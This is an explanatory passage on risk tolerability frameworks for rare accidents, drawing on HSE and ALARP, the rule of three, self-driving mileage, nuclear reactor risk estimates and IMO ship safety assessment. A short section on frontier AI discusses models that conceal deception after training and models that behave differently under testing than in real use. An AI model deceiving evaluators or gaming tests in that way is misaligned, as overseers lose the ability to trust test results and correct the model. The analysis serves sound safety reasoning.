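# Risk tolerability frameworks for decisions with little or no incident data

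## What a tolerability framework decides, and what missing incident data does to it

A risk tolerability framework is a set of rules for deciding whether an activity is safe enough to continue. Regulators and companies use such frameworks for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft. Since about 2023, AI developers have borrowed parts of them, mostly by setting limits on what a model can do instead of limits on risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote an influential version for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to work hazards in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

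In these frameworks, risk combines how often a harmful event happens with how severe its consequences are. HSE distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is anything with the potential to do harm. A tank of acid is a hazard even if nobody goes near it. The risk depends on who goes near it, how often, and what protects them from the acid.

### A steam valve on a risk matrix

A former ExxonMobil risk engineer lists real industry risks with made-up probabilities in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In one example, a refinery valve that lets out steam when a worker opens it has a 1 in 10 chance of scalding somebody in a given year. The list also includes an ageing tower that might collapse and kill bystanders (1 in 100), a heat exchanger that might explode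 and maim someone (1 in 1,000) and a toxic gas leak that might poison an operator (1 in 10,000).

To compare things so unlike each other, engineers round each probability to a power of ten, sort the injuries into a few classes, and place each item on a risk matrix: a grid of frequency categories against severity categories in which each cell has a risk level. Rounding of this kind can put two risks in the wrong order, but it makes a long list manageable. A small illustrative matrix for the refinery could look like this:

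| Yearly probability | First aid | Hospital treatment | Lasting disability | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | Tolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable |
| 1 in 100 | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable |
| 1 in 1,000 | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable | Intolerable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable |

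If a scald would need hospital treatment, the valve's initial risk is intolerable, and the plant may not keep using the valve as it is. Suppose the plant fits a shield and moves the vent away from the handle, and the estimate falls to 1 in 100. The risk that remains after such safeguards is called the residual risk, and here it is tolerable.

The plant must keep tolerable risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The plant would find it hard to justify refusing a ten-pound warning sign, but could easily justify not rebuilding the whole steam system for one valve. At 1 in 1,000, the valve's risk would be broadly acceptable, and a regulator would not usually ask for more work unless the plant had yet to take some reasonable measure.

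HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. Society puts up with a tolerable risk to get some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, and some of the people exposed may still object.

### How large the risk is, and how much is allowed

Placing the valve in a cell of the matrix is a matter of estimation, but deciding which cells are intolerable is a value judgement that engineering cannot settle. HSE calls this estimation "risk assessment" and notes that some people call the weighing of likelihoods, consequences and public attitudes "risk evaluation". Open University course material divides the work in the same way: scientists measure risks and report the uncertainty, and society as a whole, with no group privileged, decides what is tolerable.

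The estimate of the risk from domestic gas in Britain was about as good as such estimates get. In the late 1990s, gas killed roughly 1 person in 1.5 million each year through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide, which is below the one in a million that HSE uses as its guideline for a broadly acceptable risk. Nobody disputed that death rate, but HSE still stepped in with firm enforcement and publicity. The objection was that some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, who were often young.

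The separation is imperfect. HSE concedes that assessors often cannot finish an assessment without assumptions about its scope or about the relative value of risks and benefits, and that people who reject those assumptions may reject the result. Still, the distinction shows where missing incident data matters. A country can agree on a maximum yearly risk of death for any member of the public without accident records, but without them nobody can tell whether a particular activity exceeds that limit.

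### One victim or many

Limits also differ in whose risk they restrict. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills or harms a particular person. If ten operators share the steam valve equally and the chance of one scald is 1 in 10 per year, each operator's individual risk is about 1 in 100. Hiring ten more operators to share the work would halve each person's risk, but the overall chance of a scald would still be 1 in 10.

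Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that harm many people at once. A chemical works beside a town can pose a very small risk to each resident and still be capable of killing hundreds in one accident. Analysts plot societal risk as an F-N curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A hypothetical plant might have accidents that kill one or more people once in 100 years, ten or more once in 10,000 years, and a hundred or more once in a million years. Those points form a downward-sloping line, and the regulator checks whether it stays under a limit drawn on the same axes. HSE based its limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk after improvements to be just tolerable.

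The left end of an F-N curve may rest on actual accidents, but the right end, where most of the deaths would be, hardly ever does. No plant has run long enough to show how often an accident happens if it is expected only once in a million years.

### What a clean record can support

An accident-free record does carry some information about an upper limit on risk, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose each trial (a flight, an operation, a year of service) has the same probability p of an accident, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a clean run with a 5% chance satisfies

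(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an event is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace the rule to papers from 1981 and 1983 and call it very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only injury rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

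If the limit is one serious accident per 10,000 ship-years, where a ship-year is one ship in service for one year, setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000. A fleet of 1,000 ships would have to sail for 30 years without a serious accident to support a claim that it meets the limit. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 ship-years.

A new type of ship has too short a record to show that it meets the limit. Ten vessels accumulate 50 ship-years in five years, so the bound is 3/50, or 6% a year, which is 600 times the limit. This is not evidence that the ships are dangerous, because ships a hundred times safer than the limit would almost certainly have the same record.

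Self-driving cars are the best-known case. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of the report. Even 275 million miles would only set an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

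The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence when it tests components, and at that level the same formula gives only about 64 million miles. Choosing the level requires a value judgement about how sure one ought to be before putting strangers at risk, even though the result looks purely statistical.

Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has nearly driven that distance. It had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. This is strong evidence on deaths and serious injuries combined, but weaker evidence on deaths alone, because the category mixes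 the two and RAND's figure requires a run with no deaths. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026), drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that analysts still considered the number of severe incidents limited after 220 million miles.

Waymo got those miles by running a taxi service, so the evidence that would have justified putting the cars on the road wasn't available until they were already there. The company treats the mileage as a check after the fact. It judges whether its cars are ready with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

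In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, one researcher objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This seems right, but the researcher also admits that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it. Someone still has to defend that initial confidence without a driving record.

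### New, hidden and adversarial

In all these calculations, data are missing only because the event is rare, and more exposure would solve the problem if it were practical to get enough. Data can also be missing because the system is new, because incidents stay hidden, or because an adversary adapts. The rule of three works less well in each of these cases.

With a new system, n is small and older records may not apply. HSE warns that a short accident history can miss the representative accidents, while a long one includes accidents that happened in a different way. Software makes this worse, because after each large update last year's miles may no longer be valid evidence. When hazards are too uncertain for ordinary assessment, HSE builds credible scenarios of how they could cause harm and regulates as if those scenarios were true. For instance, it may treat a suspected carcinogen as a proven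 one. This is a reasonable precaution, but the frequency used in such scenarios is an assumption.

Unnoticed or unreported incidents weaken the evidence from a clean record. If records capture only a fraction d of accidents, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). If one accident in ten comes to light, 30,000 ship-years with no recorded accidents support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. If d is unknown, there is no usable bound. Many incidents go unreported even in road safety, which is closely watched; Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. *Missing data as data*, a paper on what analysts can learn from gaps in a dataset, gives the example of burglary in a city. If data from 99% of residents show no burglaries, that is decent evidence that burglary there is at least rare, but the same result from only 10% of residents is not. In medicine, *Systematic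 reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a drug trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. HSE similarly says that absence of evidence of risk is not evidence of its absence, although a persistent absence may mean something if people have searched properly.

An adversary breaks the assumption that future trials resemble past ones. If a vault has survived a thousand attempts by thieves, the rule of three puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds below 0.3%. But once a thief finds the flaw in the lock, that thief will come back and probably tell friends, and nearly every later attempt will succeed. The thousand failed attempts may also have been made by amateurs, and collecting more failures like those would not help much.

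### Which of these apply to frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Discussion of such models focuses mostly on two kinds of catastrophe. In misuse, a person uses the model to do serious harm, for example by getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In loss of control, the AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it.

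Rarity and newness apply to both. Neither has yet caused a mass-casualty disaster that would belong at the far end of an F-N curve, and developers replace their models so often that each has a short record. The engineer in MIRI's essay complains that people in that job normally have years or decades of history and detailed causal models of the plant, while AI companies have benchmarks.

Concealment also affects both misuse and loss of control. People who misuse a model have good reason to hide it. A developer may see a conversation but never learn what the user did next, and if the model's weights are free to download, the developer doesn't see the conversation either. For loss of control, the engineer borrows a distinction from refinery work between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices at once, while a flat spare is a hidden one because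 the driver finds out only when it is needed. AI developers run tests that give a model an opportunity to deceive them, and a model that does so has failed evidently. If the developers then train the model to pass those tests, they may also be training it to conceal the behaviour, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

Adaptation is easiest to see in misuse. Users whose request is refused can reword it, switch to another model or share a trick that worked. Whether adaptation applies to loss of control depends on the system. A model that simply malfunctions is not an adversary, and its failures might behave like those of any other machine. But if a model can tell a test from real use and acts differently in each, a clean test record is as weak a guide as the vault's thousand failed burglaries.

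So there is no frequency to enter on the matrix, and the engineer relies instead on expert opinion from a 2023 survey, in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The engineer uses this only to find the general region of the grid, and acknowledges that the figure covers the whole field and is not necessarily a yearly risk from any one project. A decision about a single model requires an estimate of the residual risk from that model with its safeguards in place, which is much narrower. When the essay appeared in December 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of this risk.

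## Nuclear power: setting limits for accidents that had not happened

In 1988, when HSE published limits on the risk of a major accident at a nuclear power station, no British station had ever had one. HSE based the limits on risks that people already faced in mines, on the roads and near chemical works, and left engineers to calculate how often a reactor might fail. The limits have hardly changed since, but reactors in three countries have melted down, and people still disagree about how far the meltdowns discredit the calculations.

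### The Edwards case and "gross disproportion"

ALARP comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner called Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not "reasonably practicable".

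The Court of Appeal interpreted those words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time and trouble, on the other. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The court also held that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) quotes this passage to pipeline operators.

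An employer therefore has to pay for some precautions that cost more than they are worth. The employer also bears the burden of proof, so if nobody can tell how large a risk is, the employer has not shown that a precaution would have been excessive.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still applies the test of whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells inspectors to ask what more an operator could do and why the operator should not do it, regardless of whether the operator can afford the measure. Following established good practice is usually enough for familiar hazards, but for new ones it is only a starting point, and ONR expects the operator to argue the case from first principles.

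### From Sizewell B to one in a million

The Edwards ruling covered how much effort an employer had to put into reducing risk, but not how much risk could remain. That question came up when the state electricity company applied to build Sizewell B, a kind of reactor new to Britain, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. He thought public opinion should underlie the judgement of what risk was tolerable, and that the public had too little information to make that judgement.

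The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, into a planned reactor at Hinkley Point. For workers, HSE looked for the highest risk of death that large groups in British industry ordinarily accepted. It drew the line between tolerable and intolerable at about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly the risk for groups such as coalface miners and roofers. Fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots ran greater risks, but HSE treated them as exceptions.

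For members of the public, the limit is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large industrial plant. Workers know about the risks of their job and have some choice about them. People who live nearby do not choose the plant's risks, and some are unusually vulnerable. HSE also noted that 1 in 10,000 was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought could meet it, but kept the looser limit for industry in general.

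A risk of death becomes broadly acceptable at 1 in a million a year. This is roughly the risk of electrocution at home, and people don't change their behaviour because of it. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE adds that the risk of death from all causes averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An additional risk of 1 in a million a year raises that average by about 0.01%.

These comparisons are open to challenge. Roofers who keep working at a risk of 1 in 1,000 may not think the risk is fair, and HSE accepts that people can reasonably dislike one hazard more than another of the same size. But the method suits rare accidents well, because HSE needed only death rates for mining and traffic, which it had, and no data on reactor accidents.

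In normal operation, inspectors can check the worker limit directly from badges that record each worker's radiation dose, a method that can't measure the risk of an accident that hasn't happened yet. HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert (mSv), a unit of radiation dose. International guidance limited workers to an average of 20 mSv a year. The risk at that dose is 20 × 5/100,000, or 1 in 1,000, which matches the worker limit.

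HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite" in practice and that public concern about a hazard often matters more in decisions. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year.

### Accidents that kill many people

Individual risk is a poor guide to how often a country should tolerate a disaster. HSE wanted to combine deaths, lost land, economic damage and political disruption into a single measure of harm, but nobody had agreed how to value them. Instead it looked at disasters Britain already guarded against. At Canvey Island, safety improvements had cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was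 about the most society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that 1 in 5,000 was a better aim.

It then chose a similarly serious nuclear accident for comparison, one that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, many of them through cancers years later. In 1988 it judged that one such accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of reactors, would be just tolerable. The 1992 revision set a limit for each plant instead, because governments would approve stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. A limit for each plant is easier to apply, but ten plants that each just meet it together carry about ten times the risk of one.

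Under the simpler 2001 criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE applies this particularly where society has a choice about the hazard, such as whether to let a chemical works keep operating beside a housing estate. It warns that the number may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, though the International Maritime Organization later developed its own version of the criterion for ships.

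The criterion is based on the risk that ministers accepted at Canvey, which was a calculated frequency because no accident of that size had happened there. If the calculation was wrong, the actual risk differed from the one ministers thought they were accepting, and the national limit contains the same error.

### Pricing a safety measure

Between the upper and lower limits, a company has to show that its risks are ALARP. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* includes an example. A chemical process has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At 2003 values, the harm from one explosion comes to

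20 × £1,336,800 + 40 × £207,200 + 100 × £20,500 + 200 × £300 = £37.1 million.

Over 25 years the chance of an explosion is about 25/100,000, or 1 in 4,000, so eliminating the risk is worth £37.1 million ÷ 4,000, or about £9,300. The company must then multiply this by a disproportion factor, which accounts for the "gross" in "gross disproportion". HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

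No court has set the factor. It can start at 1 and should rise with the risk, and HSE wrote in 1992 that neither regulators nor companies wanted an official number. The frequency is a bigger problem because the ceiling is directly proportional to it. If the frequency of the explosion were 1 in 10,000, the ceiling would be £930,000, and at 1 in a million it would be £9,300.

HSE makes the company test its assumptions. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so HSE is not persuaded that a measure is too expensive if its cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that. Suppose a protective system costs £200,000 and would remove the risk completely. That is about 2.2 times the £93,000 ceiling, so the company could not safely refuse to install the system unless its calculation already used pessimistic inputs. The company also cannot use a cost calculation to justify an intolerable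 risk, or to skip good practice without an alternative that is at least as effective.

Critics think this bias towards safety has gone too far in nuclear power. The argument is mainly about how much to spend on risks that are already low. The British government's independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in its interim findings that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report called for clearer rules on tolerable risk and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, for formal government directions to regulators on interpreting ALARP. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, and the target for completing the reforms is the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidance but did not intend to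 change the principles of the tolerability framework.

### When likelihood or consequences are uncertain

The 2001 document separates uncertainty, where people know what might go wrong but not how likely it is or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where they have missed something that matters. Calculation cannot remove ignorance, so HSE recommends consulting people from many disciplines and inviting criticism of the reasoning early.

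HSE gives its staff a rough guide to handling uncertainty. If they understand both likelihood and consequences fairly well, they carry out an ordinary risk assessment and test its assumptions. As the likelihood becomes less certain, they give more weight to the consequences, and at the extreme they assume the event will happen. As the consequences become less certain, they rely more on assumed scenarios, which range from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one.

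HSE invokes the precautionary principle when it has good reason to believe that serious harm could occur and the information is too poor for an ordinary assessment. A good reason could be a close resemblance to something already known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about, but not merely that someone can imagine a disaster.

Inspectors can sometimes reject a reactor design from its physics alone, without estimating how often accidents would happen. HSE's inspectors would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions its nuclear reaction can speed up when the cooling water in the core turns to steam. The extra heat makes more steam, and the reaction can run out of control.

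The weakness of this approach is that the choice of scenario can determine the outcome. HSE acknowledges that basing decisions on worst cases can systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and lead to disproportionate spending on safety. It also notes that inspecting a critical component more often can reduce uncertainty about when it will fail, but does not make it safer unless somebody acts on the findings.

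### Building a frequency from parts

Reactor engineers estimated the probability of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, and they fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

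HSE gives a simplified case in which the pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the pump failure rate by the probability that the shutdown system fails gives one accident in 10 million years.

Even after a successful shutdown the fuel stays hot, and emergency pumps must keep cooling it. Suppose the reactor has two electric emergency pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 demands, and both use a power supply that fails once in 1,000. These rates are invented, but they show how the trees fit together:

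| Step | Two electric pumps | One electric pump, one steam pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main feedwater fails | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| Both emergency pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011 | (0.01 + 0.001) × 0.01 = 0.00011 |
| Cooling is lost | About 1 in 90,000 a year | About 1 in 900,000 a year |

Adding a third electric pump would hardly help, because the shared power supply causes most of the failures. Replacing one electric pump with a steam-driven one cuts the risk tenfold. The method is most useful for showing designers where the weak point is, which it can do even if the final risk estimate is rather poor.

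The calculated risk depends on how well the analyst has found the connections between parts. If a fire or a maintenance mistake could also disable both pumps once in 1,000 demands, whatever their type, the steam pump would only roughly halve the risk. HSE warned against taking such results literally. It originally calculated the risk of a large uncontrolled release as about 1 in a million a year for each reactor, but put the true figure somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for things it could not quantify, especially human error.

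### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full calculation of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it for the US government. His team built event and fault trees for two reactors, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates. They also found that small leaks, ordinary breakdowns and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated safety debates.

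The study's summary was much bolder. It estimated that a hundred reactors together had about a one in a million chance each year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, roughly the same chance as a meteorite. The comparison counted early deaths but not cancers that would appear years later.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supported the method used in the Reactor Safety Study but not the confidence placed in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the error ranges were "greatly understated", because the data were thin and the study team had struggled to account for shared causes of failure and for how operators behave in an emergency. It also said that the report's summary described the study poorly.

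Lewis's group criticised a shortcut for estimating how often parts fail together. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent, and once in 100 if they always fail together. The study's analysts often took the geometric mean of these two rates, here once in 1,000. This figure is a compromise between two assumptions and is not based on evidence about the pumps.

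Understating the error in a risk estimate matters even when the central estimate is right. Suppose the estimated risk is 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The tenfold gap is a safety margin, meant to cover error in the estimate. It is large enough if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, but not by a factor of thirty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

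### Three Mile Island and the 1986 safety goals

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down correctly, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A lamp on the control panel made the valve appear closed. According to HSE, the operators misread the signals and deliberately suspended the emergency core cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity.

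Both supporters and critics of WASH-1400 could cite the Three Mile Island accident as evidence. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers. But American reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, and the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years put the chance of a melt in that time at under 2.5%. The operators' mistake was also hard to represent in a fault tree or event tree. The emergency cooling had started as designed, but the operators cut it back because they misunderstood what was happening.

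In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators reduced the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island, but the reactor was at low power and was not damaged. In a 1982 study for the NRC, Minarick and Kukielka used near misses of this kind to estimate how often cores would suffer severe damage. For each incident, they estimated how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. An incident with one safeguard left, which had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, counted as a hundredth of an accident. The incidents from 1969 to 1979 gave a total rate of between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the WASH-1400 figure. The nuclear industry's safety institute argued that this was far too high. A few incidents, including Three Mile Island, made up most of the total, but the method had the advantage of using real events. It works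 only where operators report their near misses.

The NRC set its safety goals in August 1986. The first is that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The second applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million a year. This is half the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable and 200 times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public, but the NRC's goal is an aim for the industry, while HSE's upper limit is a level of risk that a plant may not exceed.

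Checking these goals requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the health effects of radiation. The NRC therefore also proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and in 1990 it accepted a core-damage frequency of once in 10,000 reactor-years as a working target. Core damage is a convenient stand-in for harm to the public because analysts can estimate its frequency without modelling what happens outside the reactor.

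### Predictions and the record of core melts

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five have had severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate WASH-1400 predicted.

How bad this record looks depends on how the accidents are counted. A tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts by flooding the site and knocking out emergency power, and counting them as one accident reduces the total from five to three. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 8%, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. The chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. Including partial melts at three earlier reactors (Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980) would instead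 raise the total to eight, and longer lists that include experimental plants reach about a dozen.

Defenders of the calculations object to the comparison. WASH-1400 analysed two American water-cooled reactors, so Chernobyl, a design that British inspectors would reject, is weak evidence about its accuracy. Operators and regulators also made many changes after Three Mile Island, and an average over 60 years hides any improvement. Critics reply that one can find a reason to exclude almost any accident after it has happened. At Fukushima, the operator had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that struck was about 14 metres. Excluding the site as exceptional would remove from the record the kind of error to which the calculations are prone.

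*Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) takes the critics' approach. It divides the four meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima that released large amounts of radioactivity by about 14,500 reactor-years, and rounds the result to 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. This rate is a reasonable starting point for estimating the fallout that the world's existing reactors might produce. It is much less useful for deciding whether to license a new reactor, whose design and site may both differ from those of the reactors that failed.

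The accident record of the world's reactors rules out very optimistic claims about their average safety. If the average rate had been one core melt in a million reactor-years, even three separate accidents by now would be almost impossible. But the record cannot rule out the newer estimates for American plants. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. The NRC's working target is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, so nearly half a century without a melt is still too short to show that the plants meet it.

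## Shipping: the International Maritime Organization's Formal Safety Assessment

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for international shipping, uses the same limits on individual risk as HSE. It uses them to decide whether thousands of ships must all carry new equipment or follow a new design rule, whereas a nuclear regulator decides whether one plant may run. IMO's method, Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), can draw on the accident records of a whole fleet, so data are less scarce than for a single reactor. Even so, studies using FSA have disagreed about whether a safety measure was worth having.

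### From an oil platform to ship rules

In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. FSA began at least partly as a response to that disaster, according to IMO's introduction to the method, *Formal Safety Assessment*. IMO admits that, in the past, governments too often waited to act until something went wrong, and that their responses often owed more to public opinion and politics than to technical merit.

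The United Kingdom proposed Formal Safety Assessment to IMO in 1993, as the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for ships and inspect them, recounts in *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). IMO issued its first full instructions, *Guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA)* (2002), after its safety and environment committees approved them.

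The method has five steps. Analysts list what might go wrong on a type of ship and estimate how likely and how bad each accident would be. They then look for ways to reduce the risk, compare the cost of each measure with its benefit, and recommend what IMO should do. A study can cover every kind of accident or only one, such as fire. Governments and industry bodies carry out the studies, and IMO's member states decide what to do with them.

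### Adding two scores

Suppose a cargo fire on some type of ship happens once in 1,000 ship-years and kills ten of the 20 crew. The figures are invented. To rank this fire against other hazards, analysts give it a frequency index and a severity index, which IMO set out in tables in the 2018 version of its guidelines. In *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), Germany and IACS proposed adding the formulas behind the tables:

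Frequency index = 6 + log₁₀(F), where F is the number of accidents per ship-year.

Severity index = 3 + log₁₀(S), where S is the number of equivalent fatalities per accident.

Equivalent fatalities put deaths and injuries on one scale. A death counts as 1, a severe injury as 0.1 and a minor injury as 0.01. The fire therefore scores 3 for frequency and 4 for severity, and its risk index is 3 + 4 = 7.

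Analysts add the scores because they are logarithms. Risk here is frequency multiplied by severity, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The fire causes an average of 1/1,000 × 10 = 0.01 deaths per ship-year, and any other hazard with the same average also scores 7. A tenfold error in the frequency moves the index by only one point, so the fire should score 8 if its true frequency is 1 in 100 and 6 if it is 1 in 10,000. This makes the scale convenient for rough estimates.

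The lowest frequency on the scale, "extremely remote", scores 1 and corresponds to one accident in 20 years across a world fleet of 5,000 ships, or 1 in 100,000 ship-years. By the rule of three, even 20 years without an accident across that whole fleet could not confirm such a score.

The 2018 severity table also stops at 4, for accidents that kill about ten people. A ferry disaster that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 ship-years causes an average of 0.01 deaths per ship-year, the same as the cargo fire. The formula gives it a severity of 6 and a total score of 7, but with severity capped at 4 it would score 5. Germany and IACS suggested adding a note that analysts should use higher severity scores for accidents with more deaths, which would remove this error.

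The index only ranks hazards so that analysts know which to study closely, so a score of 7 does not mean that a risk is intolerable. In 2018 another IMO body agreed to a procedure that used a coloured risk matrix to choose safety issues for urgent action. IMO's FSA experts rejected the procedure's criteria as inappropriate. They found the colours misleading and objected to identifying a safety issue from a single accident, as IACS's *Comments on the report of the Experts Group on Formal Safety Assessment* (2020) records.

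### Limits for people on board and ashore

To find out whether a risk is tolerable, analysts calculate it for a particular person:

Individual risk = frequency of the accident × probability that the accident kills the person × share of time the person is exposed.

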